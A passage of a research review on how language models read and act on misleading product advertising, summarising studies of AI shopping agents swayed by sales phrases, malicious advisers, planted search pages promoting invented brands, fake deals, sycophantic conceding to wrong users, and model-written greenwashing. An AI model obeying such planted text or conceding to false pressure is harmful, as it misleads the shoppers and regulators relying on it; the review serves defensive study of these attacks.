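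| Benevolence ($\lambda$) | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 96% |

The commission is another possible reason for the recommendation, which makes the recommendation weaker evidence about the product. The commission hardly matters if the speaker is very benevolent. LumaSleep's own maker belongs near the top of the table, where praise barely changes the odds. But a seller's other statements can still be informative. Misstating the £24 price could lead to refunds or a fine, which reduces the seller's gain from lying, so a rational reader can trust the price more than "No. 1 with sleep experts".

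People reason much as the model predicts. In the first experiment, 626 participants judged a credit card, a house or a medical prescription recommended by people of varying closeness and incentives. Their average judgments correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. However, subtracting the speaker's incentive from their benevolence predicted the judgments about as well. The second experiment separated the two explanations by linking the speaker's and listener's rewards, for example by splitting a referral bonus between them. Larger bonuses then increased trust, which the rational model predicts but the subtraction rule doesn't. An advertiser could exploit this by appearing to share the buyer's interests, with a line such as "we only succeed if you sleep".

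### From simple scenarios to YouTube sponsorships

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, first tested whether models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant to share. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in noisy pictures, then saw another player's estimate. Like people, they moved their own estimates further towards the other player's when they had "spied" it than when it was offered as advice. They also moved less when the two players were competing. But when the models wrote out their reasoning, they relied more on both kinds of information, moving more than 60% of the way to the other player's estimate in three of four cases, compared with 34% to 37% for people.

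The second experiment gave ten models scenarios like the credit card one. Each model separately rated the speaker's trustworthiness, the value of the incentive and the quality of the recommended option. Wu and colleagues used the model's own ratings of trust and incentives to calculate what a rational listener would conclude about quality. The correlation between that prediction and the model's quality rating was 0.79 to 0.91 for the four leading non-reasoning models. It was about 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.29 to 0.61 for three small models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 as the buyer but showed no vigilance when it advised a user (−0.14). These scores measure how consistently a model applies its own ratings of the speaker, so a model that rated every seller as too trustworthy could still score highly.

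For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand and product names, and asked three models for the same kinds of ratings. They also tried adding a sentence that told the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The table shows the range of correlations across four ways of asking:

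| Model | Original prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The sentence raised all 12 correlations, eight of them by a statistically significant amount, but they all stayed well below the scores in the simple scenarios. Even with the sentence, models generally did worse on the longest quarter of the transcripts than on the shortest. When GPT-4o took the buyer's role and answered without writing out its reasoning, its correlation was 0.39 on the shortest and zero on the longest. Wu and colleagues suggest that other details distract the models from the speaker's motives. The evidence on length is weaker than it looks. Six of the 24 correlations were zero apart from rounding error, which suggests that the ratings or predictions barely varied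 in those groups.

The drop on YouTube segments may also overstate the models' failure. The scenarios ranged from a stranger with a $1,000 bonus to a romantic partner with none, whereas every YouTube channel had a sponsor. With less variation in motives, correlations would tend to fall even for a vigilant reader. The transcripts also describe the products, and a model that based its rating on those details would differ from a prediction that ignores them. Having people rate the same transcripts would help separate these explanations.

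All three models in the YouTube test date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it on current ones. The closest recent evidence comes from tasks in which an adviser tries to influence an AI agent's decisions.

### Agents that recognise bad advice and follow it

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models as agents, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5. In the shopping task, the agent had to choose the best of four real marketplace listings for the same kind of item and avoid a scam. In the other tasks, it had to find a safe download among dangerous websites or choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, advised the agent. It knew the right answer and had secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

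Without advice, the models succeeded in 67% to 74% of cases on average. Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points overall and by 46.1 points in the shopping tasks. Helpful advice raised it by 19.9 points. Models that did well without advice weren't reliably better at resisting bad advice. The experiment had only 24 tasks, ten of them about shopping, so the figures for individual models are rough.

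The agents could usually tell malicious advice from helpful advice when asked, but they didn't use that judgment when they acted. When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice.

A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 of the lost points. A "vigilance harness", software that controls what the model sees at each stage, recovered 36.4. It uses three separate queries: one extracts the recommended action from the advice, one rates that action without seeing the advice, and one chooses an action as if there were no adviser. The harness starts with an estimate of the adviser's benevolence, $\lambda = 0.5$, and updates it from the rating $v$. With the settings in the experiment, the first update works out as

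$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = 0.5 + 0.25\,v|v|$$

The agent follows advice that conflicts with its own choice only when $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ exceeds the agent's expected accuracy without help. For an agent that is right 70% of the time, the rating has to be above 0.89. In a task with a single decision, such as a purchase, the harness therefore rejects conflicting advice unless it looks almost perfect.

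This also explains why the harness removed 17.2 of the 19.9 points that helpful advice had added. On average, agents using it scored about 4 points below their unadvised score with a malicious adviser and 3 points above it with a helpful one, so it protects them largely by making them ignore the adviser. An extractor can't ignore the seller, because it has to record the seller's text. But it could still use separate queries, as the harness does, to assess a claim without the surrounding sales pitch.

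### Truth bias and blanket suspicion

A reader can also be too trusting without considering anyone's motives, because of truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are. In Markowitz and Hancock (2024), *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, people judged 59% to 64% of messages honest, depending on the prompt, while early language models judged 67% to 99% honest. People were hardly better than chance at identifying lies. GPT-4 did not suspect deception unless the prompt raised the possibility, and extraction prompts normally don't.

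Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested eight models on whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, were honest. In the main comparison, reasoning models labelled 59% of the reviews honest on average, and non-reasoning models 71%. Individual models ranged from 45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 91% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's reasoning model labelled 79% honest, compared with 55% for its non-reasoning model, so reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the bias toward judging reviews honest.

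Making a model less trusting doesn't necessarily make it better at telling fake reviews from genuine ones. When told that a review might be deceptive, OpenAI's o3 caught 75% of the fakes, up from 59%, and still recognised about three-quarters of the genuine reviews. Claude 3.5 Haiku also caught more fakes (43%, up from 33%), but much of its change was general suspicion, as its accuracy on genuine reviews fell from 92% to 74%.

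Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured the two effects separately. Simulated users disagreed with a model's answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. If $H$ is the share of right users to whom the model concedes and $F$ the share of wrong ones, its ability to tell them apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that concedes to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones scores about 1.7. One that concedes to 95% and 85% scores only 0.6, although it accepts more valid corrections. Two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models stayed below 0.9.

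When users cited a textbook that the model couldn't consult, five of the seven models became more likely to concede. Four of the seven, including one that hadn't become more likely to concede, got worse at telling correct users from incorrect ones. More forceful wording had little effect on most models and made the GPT-6 models less likely to concede. These were users arguing with a chatbot, but LumaSleep's "pilot study, 24 adults" also appeals to evidence that an extractor can't inspect. Telling the models to change their answers only for good reasons mostly made them less likely to concede, whether the user was right or wrong. Only one of the three models that Basta and colleagues tried this on got better at telling the two apart.

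Full arguments may be harder to resist than mere assertions, and sellers can use language models to write them. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) had GPT-3.5 and three Llama-2 models write over 10,000 explanations defending false judgments about exam answers. When GPT-3.5 read such explanations, its accuracy fell from nearly 70% to about 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. More capable models resisted only slightly better. The models in this study are now obsolete, and Basta and colleagues' test applied pressure without arguments, so neither study shows how well current models would resist a well-argued advertisement.

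### Can trust wait until a later step?

An extractor has little need for vigilance when handling asserted claims. Its job is to record what LumaSleep claims, and a regulator or shopping assistant can decide later what to believe. An extractor that discounted sellers' claims might leave out those that a regulator needs to investigate. This works if the record keeps the claim's wording and qualifiers and names the seller as its source, and if someone later checks the claim against independent evidence.

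Copying the ad's wording works less well when a field requires interpretation. If the schema asks for "evidence of effectiveness", the extractor has to decide what "clinically tested" implies, and the answer depends on how far it trusts the seller. If it enters "clinically proven", a later program that has only the record can't check that inference against the ad. Distrust of the seller should therefore limit what the extractor infers, but not change what it copies.

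Later steps may also fail to check claims. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models workplace chats in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one, an analyst estimated customer retention at 75% from 2,400 accounts, with an impossibly narrow margin of error of 0.03 percentage points. The models identified this flaw in at least 95% of cases when they reviewed the analyst's claim alone. When they combined all four sources, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the margin in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on the analyst anyway. In a marketing version with a subtler error, models rarely spotted the flaw even when they saw the claim alone. Across three scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

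Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting the models to check statistics produces blanket scepticism, but their figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are more encouraging. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst), the prompt lowered the model's reliance on the analyst by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.05 when they were valid. Still, a shopping assistant that combines several catalogue records may not question a suspicious one, especially since most models in Kwon's tests followed confident wording whatever its source.

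Extraction can also remove signs of deception before anyone looks for them. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and Llama 3.3 rewrite personal stories to fool a classifier, a program trained to separate true stories from invented ones. Llama made 90.6% of the invented stories pass as true, compared with 52.7% for people. But it made only 4.2% of the true stories look invented, compared with 52.2% for people.

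Even when Llama paraphrased the invented stories without being told to deceive, the classifier labelled 35.4% of them true. The classifier was a small specialised program, and personal stories differ from advertisements, so the figure may not apply to language models reading them. But an extractor also rewords what it reads, so a later check for deception may need the seller's original sentences as well as the extracted record.

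## Does persuasive or false product text change what models recommend and buy?

Sellers can influence what shopping assistants choose by changing the text the assistants read. In experiments, adding a single sentence has made models pick one of two matched products nearly every time, and altering a few web pages has made them recommend brands that don't exist. These results are relevant to extraction because the same models read the same kind of text. But a model can record every fact correctly and still choose badly, so a changed choice doesn't prove that the model would extract facts incorrectly.

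### The same product in more persuasive words

People who ask an AI agent for the best magnesium supplement often get an answer based on comparison articles. Alhamoud's *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* presents FramingBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether the wording of such articles affects how models rank products. It applies 19 techniques from advertising and communication research in 10 consumer areas without changing the product specifications. All seven models, including GPT-5.4, changed their rankings. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases. That would be a very large effect for one of five evenly matched products, which would otherwise come first about 20% of the time, but a small one for a product that was already the favourite.

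*LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* also reports that standard defences against prompt injection hardly helped. Sanitising the article before the model read it worked better, as did having users state their own criteria.

In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested individual sales techniques. They gave six models a list of ten fictitious coffee machines or cameras, asked for suggestions, and repeated each set-up 100 times. When marketing experts added a sentence such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!" to one product's description, models recommended it an average of 22 to 42 percentage points more often, depending on the model. These averages include only the products with a statistically significant change (six to ten out of ten), so they somewhat overstate the typical effect.

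Some techniques that work on people backfired with models. Descriptions suggesting that stock was low reduced recommendation rates by 14 to 23 points where the change was significant, and descriptions aimed at an exclusive clientele reduced them by 16 to 46 points. Claims of popularity still raised rates by 13 to 38 points when models were instructed to focus on product features.

Effects were smaller on real Amazon listings. In one test of ten laptops with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, claims of popularity raised the recommendation rates of three (from 12% to 30%, 2% to 13%, and 12% to 32%) but had no significant effect on the other seven. Filandrianos and colleagues point out that real descriptions are longer and already full of sales language, so any one addition has less effect.

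An agent on a shopping site also has to move between pages and decide what to remember. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on a simulated shop using ABxLab, software that alters a page just before the agent sees it. The agent looked at two real products of the same kind and put the one it judged better in its cart. In some trials, ABxLab added a line under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a statement that the review site Wirecutter had named it a top pick. Thirty people made 1,500 choices between the same products.

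The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for six of the models:

| Chooser | Higher customer rating | Added line, ordinary pairs | Added line, equal price and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
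| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.9 | not tested |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension, but when lines were added to ordinary pairs, nine of the 17 models shifted less than people did. The largest effects appeared when the two products had the same price and rating, a comparison that no people made. For models such as o3, the added line seems to work mainly as a tie-breaker. GPT-4.1 Nano's zero shift isn't a sign of good judgment, because it almost always chose whichever product it had viewed first.

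A model can also have good reason to act on an added line. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price per item, and a no-returns policy is a real drawback. The Wirecutter recommendation had the largest effect, and it would be useful evidence if it were genuine.

As in FramingBench, the user's request made a large difference. The added line had almost no effect on the six models tested when they were told that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, but they followed it almost every time when told that the user valued such recommendations highly. Sales language can therefore influence agents most when the request is vague, such as "add the best product".

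### What a phrase is worth in money

Choice rates can't distinguish a strong phrase from a very strong one once the model picks the product every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solved this by making the more persuasive product more expensive. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one, and asked which to recommend. Then they raised its price in steps of a few percent. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model still chooses it at a price premium $g$, the sentence's price equivalent is the smallest premium that brings the choice down to even odds:

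$$\mathrm{PE} = \inf\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}$$

Suppose a model chose the product in 60% of trials at a 12% premium and in 40% at an 18% premium. Interpolating to 50% gives a price equivalent of 15%, so the sentence would offset a premium of about $20 on a pair of $130 headphones. Each product appeared first in half of the trials because models tend to favour the first option.

These are the price equivalents for headphones, in percent:

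| Added sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 15.1 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0 or less | 0.0 | 0.0 |
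| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 0.0 |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with over 10,000 customers in all 144 trials. It also chose a product with a neutral factual sentence almost every time, but stopped choosing it when it cost only 2% more.

The last row is the best evidence that wording alone can affect a choice. One product's text stated a fact positively, and its rival's stated the same fact as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o accepted a 22% higher price for the product with the positive wording, while Llama 3.3 showed no preference between the two wordings. Bestseller claims are harder to interpret because a product's popularity may be a reason to buy it.

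Some claims influenced the models more than others. GPT-4o gave almost no weight to "recommended by audio experts" on a coffee machine (1.9%), but much more to a recommendation from relevant experts (21.6%). It also treated a percentage and the equivalent fraction the same.

Price equivalents are hard to compare across models because they depend on both the phrase's effect on a model's choices and the model's sensitivity to price. In the simplest version of Buecheler and colleagues' theory, the price equivalent is the effect divided by the sensitivity, so halving the sensitivity doubles the price equivalent. When two products were identical except that one cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one in 1% of trials and GPT-4o mini in 35%. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the product with the stronger bestseller claims at more than double the price, mostly because it barely reacted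 to price.

Sellers may be able to gain an advantage by rewording a description without adding a claim. With GPT-4o, twelve truthful rewrites of one product description, all containing the same facts and sales claims, had price equivalents between 2.3% and 8.0%. That test used one pair of products, and the main results used only six pairs per category. Changing the wording of the question moved the figures for strong phrases by up to about 8 points, so the ranking of phrases is more reliable than the exact percentages.

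Putting an advertisement into labelled fields may do little to neutralise its sales language if the persuasive phrase is still in one of them. In one side result, Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of text, valued the claim about 10,000 customers at 2.0% when it received the product descriptions as ordinary text and 10.8% when it received them as structured data.

### Planted pages and invented brands

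A seller can also publish falsehoods on other websites and wait for an assistant to find them. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports that China Central Television exposed a black market for this service in March 2026. Its operators could use fake reviews to get an invented brand into the top recommendations of popular Chinese AI assistants within hours.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* tested 13 models with a framework called SearchGEO, which inserts pages promoting a chosen product or service into search results. The models searched for answers to 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six kinds of manipulation, for 308 cases per model. The attack success rate, the share of manipulated cases in which the answer recommended the promoted product or service,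 ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The most effective pages looked like good evidence. On average, one page from a fake institution succeeded in 14% of cases, three pages that seemed to agree independently in 25%, and three that cited one another in 37%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate for seemingly independent sources rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made little difference.

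Failed attacks could still influence the answer. In 15% of the cases where pages that cited one another didn't win a recommendation, the answer was still noticeably closer to the seller's claim than in the clean run. A test that counts only endorsements would miss these shifts, which resemble directional errors in extraction.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. But in a smaller test on add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI assistant, Sonnet wrongly rejected the real software or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases with no planted pages. Attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded only 0.8% of the time in the main test. In the smaller test, it handled the cases without planted pages well but accepted an invented add-on in all 10 manipulated cases. An extractor could similarly leave out a genuine but unfamiliar brand or accept a fake certification.

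Luo and Chen tested a subtler manipulation with their benchmark, FORGE, which starts with real search results for 225 types of product and service. In the top three pages, they replaced the most prominent brand with an invented one and left the rest of the text alone. They then gave all ten pages to 12 models and asked for recommendations. The share of answers that recommended the invented brand ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral-3R. When models recommended the invented brand, they usually placed it near the top of the list.

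Models were least likely to recommend an invented brand in markets they already had information about. On average, they recommended one in 23% of cases for phones and computers, 60% for supplements and 82% for restaurants. In a smaller test on electronics, altering only the top page fooled the most vulnerable models 27% of the time, but altering one lower page had little effect. Models would be at high risk of being misled about a new supplement brand like LumaSleep, because they have no earlier information to compare it with.

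SearchGEO and FORGE disagree about which models are safest. The table compares the four models that appear in both, using the tests with three manipulated pages:

| Model | FORGE: invented brand in top three pages | SearchGEO: three pages that seem to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 9.1% |

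The order is almost reversed. Language probably isn't the main reason, because although FORGE's main test was in Chinese, eight of the 12 models scored within 10 points of their Chinese results on an English version. SearchGEO let the models run more searches, and its planted pages were written to promote a product, which may have made them look suspicious to Claude. FORGE's altered pages were mostly genuine reviews, and its prompt told models to give a recommendation directly. Whatever the explanation, one benchmark isn't enough to call a model resistant to false product text.

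The studies also disagree about whether reasoning helps. Turning it off in two open models reduced FORGE's success against them by 18 and 9 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode made no consistent difference in Filandrianos and colleagues' tests. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a result more favourable to reasoning, from a points game with no products or advertisements. Most models followed misleading highlights 83% to 100% of the time, compared with 57% for people, but models that spent much more effort on reasoning behaved more like people. Players in that game could pay to uncover the true values, whereas a model reading FORGE's altered pages had no such option, and more reasoning may just have led it to find more arguments for the fake.

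Warnings also had mixed results. Telling models to be careful with unfamiliar brands raised FORGE's average success by 10.5 points, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. SearchGEO's defensive prompt, which also asked for cross-checking, lowered success for all three models tested, from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Luo and Chen could remove 95% of the invented brands by allowing only those that a model would have named without the web pages, but this also removed about two-thirds of the legitimate recommendations. Putting professionally edited pages ahead of forums and blogs was safer, but lowered the rate only from 50.4% to 42.1%.

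### Fake deals, fake stores and unread details

Reports from the 2026 holiday season suggest that shoppers face similar problems outside these benchmarks. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If every model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. These rates count purchases, so they don't distinguish models that misunderstood the offer from models that understood it and bought anyway.

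Assistants also sent people to fraudulent shops by accident, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026). Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that the company Podqi found fraudulent or invalid websites in over 18% of chatbot answers, and that another company, Spokeo, found 65 fake sites imitating 60 brands. The 18% may not measure deception alone, because an invalid website could be a broken or invented link. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, also found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers.

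An accurate record of a store's text isn't enough to show that the store is fake, just as an accurate record of an advertisement isn't enough to expose an outright lie in it. Finding the fraud requires evidence about the seller, such as who registered the site or whether the brand recognises it.

Agents can also choose badly because they don't read the relevant text. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop where looking at product details had an artificial cost. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, reports that the models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they faced this cost and had only a vague instruction. A seller could exploit this by showing a low pack price in the search results and putting the pack size on another page. An extractor that reads that page in full would avoid this error, but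 one that works from search summaries wouldn't.

### Misreading and misweighing

Suppose an agent is choosing between LumaSleep, which costs £273 for the first year, and a rival supplement that costs £15 a month, or £180 for the year. The agent misreads the advertisement if it records LumaSleep's price as £9 a month and chooses it because £108 a year is less than £180. If it calculates the £273 correctly but still chooses LumaSleep because it is advertised as "No. 1 with sleep experts", it has given that claim too much weight. Both errors lead to the same purchase, but only the misreading would also produce a wrong price if the agent were filling in a product catalogue.

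A misleading price can also cause an extraction error without changing the agent's choice. If the rival cost £300, the agent might choose LumaSleep whether it recorded LumaSleep's price as £108 or £273. Tests of recommendations can therefore miss extraction errors as well as suggest ones that don't exist.

In much of the evidence on persuasive wording, models seem to read the facts correctly but weigh them badly. Buecheler and colleagues' product cards listed the price and rating separately from the description, and GPT-4o almost always detected when one of two identical products cost 10% more. It could evidently read the price, yet it accepted a higher one for a product with a popularity claim. ABxLab's results with user preferences suggest the same, because models easily ignored the sales line when told to, which they probably couldn't have done if they had confused it with the product's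 specifications. Similarly, agents in Robinson and colleagues' experiment followed advice that they had themselves rated as harmful.

The effect of advertised discounts is harder to interpret. Filandrianos and colleagues tested two changes to a coffee machine's listing. One halved the price without mentioning the cut, and the other advertised a discount but left the price unchanged. For the products with a significant change, the real price cut raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recommendation rate by 1 point and the advertised discount raised it by 37. We can't tell from the recommendation rate whether the word "discount" attracted the model or the model subtracted the discount from the listed price and recorded a price that nobody offered.

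FORGE's altered pages name an invented brand, so an extractor that lists it has copied the text accurately. A model that recommends the brand may have read the page correctly but relied on it wrongly. Some models also added claims that weren't on the pages. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that technical communities frequently recommended an invented screen protector called Langyu, which none of the three altered pages claimed. Answers that recommended an invented brand used phrases suggesting popularity 1.5 to 11 times as often as answers that resisted it. Such additions would be false entries in an extracted record, so a changed recommendation sometimes comes with a reading error.

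Luo and Chen also took a rare direct measurement of extraction from ordinary web pages. Before altering any pages, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite identify the most prominent brand on 2,250 of them. In 48.2% of cases, its first choice matched the brand that a human reviewer approved. Its errors included naming a hotel's district and giving the product name "Brooks Glycerin 22" instead of the brand for running shoes. A second reviewer agreed with the first on only 75.3% of a sample, so some pages had no obvious answer. Nobody repeated the test on the altered pages, so it gives a baseline for a cheap model but doesn't measure how many more errors deception causes.

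ABxLab's agents were instructed to write down useful information before leaving a page, and these notes could help separate the two errors. In one example, the agent noted the headset's price ($38.99), its rating (70% from two reviews) and the added warning that it couldn't be returned. Cherep and colleagues used another model to check which features the notes mentioned and which had decided the choice, but they didn't report whether the recorded values were correct. Checking the notes against the original pages would show how often a persuasive line changed the recorded price or rating.

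A stronger test would extend the paired test. Half of the agents would see the plain advertisement and half the deceptive one, and some in each half would also receive a correct record, including the full price and all conditions. The results might look like this, with invented figures for how often the agent chose LumaSleep:

| What the agent receives | Plain wording | Deceptive wording |
|---|---|---|
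| Advertisement only | 30% | 70% |
| Advertisement and correct record | 30% | 55% |

The deceptive wording raises purchases by 40 points without the correct record and by 25 points with it. The 15-point drop is a rough estimate of the harm from misreading, and the remaining 25 points suggest misweighing. The plain version serves as a control. If the correct record also changed choices there, its effect would not be limited to correcting errors. It might also draw attention to the price, for example.

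An agent might still ignore the correct record and rely on its own misreading of the advertisement. To check for this, researchers could ask each agent, right after it chose, for the first-year price and the evidence behind the "No. 1" claim. They could also give a new agent only the record that a model had extracted from the deceptive advertisement. If that agent chose LumaSleep more often than an agent given only the correct record, this would show that extraction errors alone can change a purchase.

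## Can models tell that an advertisement is misleading?

Models can recognise some misleading advertisements, which could let an extraction system send those advertisements to a person before their claims reach a catalogue. Models seem to do best when an advertisement contains a phrase that a rule forbids or lacks a statement that a rule requires. They can't tell from the wording alone that "clinically tested" refers to a failed trial. Nobody knows how many misleading advertisements models miss, not even the regulator that has used them on tens of millions of advertisements.

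### Sixty million advertisements a year

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) runs what appears to be the largest system of this kind, Active Ad Monitoring. According to an ASA briefing note, software captures ads from social media, search engines and websites. Machine-learning models, and more and more often large language models, then pick out ads that concern a given topic or may have a specific problem. Every week, ASA experts receive a list of these ads with explanations of the possible problems and decide which to pursue.

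The system scanned 28 million ads in 2024, ten times as many as in 2023. In 2025 it scanned 59.6 million, according to the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*. These volumes are a poor measure of how much deception the system catches. The number of ads amended or removed fell by 34% in 2025, to 22,383, and all but 399 of those were for prescription-only medicines. UK rules ban advertising such medicines to the public, so an ad for a weight-loss injection can break the rules without misleading anyone.

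The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* credits the system with all 22,383, but ASA and CAP's *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025* attributes them to the regulator's overall work, which included resolving more than 40,000 complaints. The Media Leader also links the system to 68 formal rulings, 23% of those the ASA published. These rulings are probably a better measure of the system's contribution.

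A trial on alcohol advertising came closer to measuring what the system misses. The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) describes how a large language model checked nearly 6,000 online ads against the alcohol section of the UK advertising code. The prompt included the rules, examples from past rulings and principles that ASA experts use. The experts then reviewed every ad the model flagged and a sample of those it did not flag.

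About 40% of the ads the model flagged had a possible breach, and it found about 65% of all the ads with possible breaches. For every 100 ads it flagged, it therefore missed about 22 that had possible breaches. The 65% is a rough estimate because the sample of unflagged ads probably contained few breaches, given that 96% of the ads for alcoholic drinks were very likely compliant.

The 65% also isn't the detection rate for misleading ads, because many of the breaches involved encouraging heavy drinking or appealing to children. One of the examples closest to deceptive wording was "Gentle on the Waistline", which the model flagged as an unauthorised health claim. Among ads for alcohol-free drinks, 48% had a potential problem, nearly always a missing or unclear statement of alcohol strength. A model can check for this kind of omission because the rule specifies what the ad must contain.

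### Finding a claim is easier than judging it

The ASA's study of environmental claims, the *Pulse Report* (2026), was much larger and also closer to information extraction. It covered 7.7 million ads that the system captured between September and November 2025. One model removed ads without a green theme. A large language model then decided whether each remaining ad made an environmental claim and extracted the relevant words. A final step labelled the claim absolute ("eco-friendly") or comparative ("greener"). The system found claims in 61,000 ads, and about 75% were absolute. Absolute claims are riskier because advertisers need stronger evidence for them.

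On a set of ads that people had labelled, precision was about 87% and recall about 63%. Recall was much higher for explicit terms, at 93% for "plastic free" and 88% for "biodegradable". The system did worse on terms such as "ethical" and "save money on energy bills", which even experts don't consistently interpret as environmental claims. If the overall rates hold for the full collection, the number of ads with an environmental claim was about

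$$\frac{61{,}000 \times 0.87}{0.63} \approx 84{,}000$$

and the system missed about 31,000 of them. An extractor with the same weakness would record most of what advertisers assert about the environment but lose much of what they only imply.

We don't know how many of the 61,000 ads, or of the 31,000 that the system probably missed, were misleading. The ASA didn't judge whether any of them complied with its rules, and a company with good evidence may legitimately call its packaging biodegradable.

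In an earlier check for breaches by airlines, the ASA found only five clear ones in about 140,000 ads. Airlines may have largely stopped making the claims that the ASA ruled against in 2023. But if the experts saw only the ads that the models had picked out, as in the system's usual procedure, they would not have counted any breaches that the models missed.

### Climate disclosures that models rewrite and score

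Companies can use a model to make their environmental record look better to another model. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, score answers about emissions targets that European companies had submitted to CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures. In one method, the model rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, it compared an answer with 24 others and estimated how often that answer would win. Both methods separated companies on CDP's list of environmental leaders from the rest fairly well.

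GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the answers of 100 companies that weren't on the list, with instructions to "greenwash" them. In the table, the gap is the distance between these companies' scores and the leaders' scores, as a fraction of the scale:

| Version of the answers | Average rating | Comparisons won | Gap in ratings | Gap in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 48.2% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
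| No invented facts, same length | 3.20 | 50.8% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| No invented facts, any length | 3.52 | 58.7% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| No limits | 3.59 | 61.8% | 0.02 | 0.08 |

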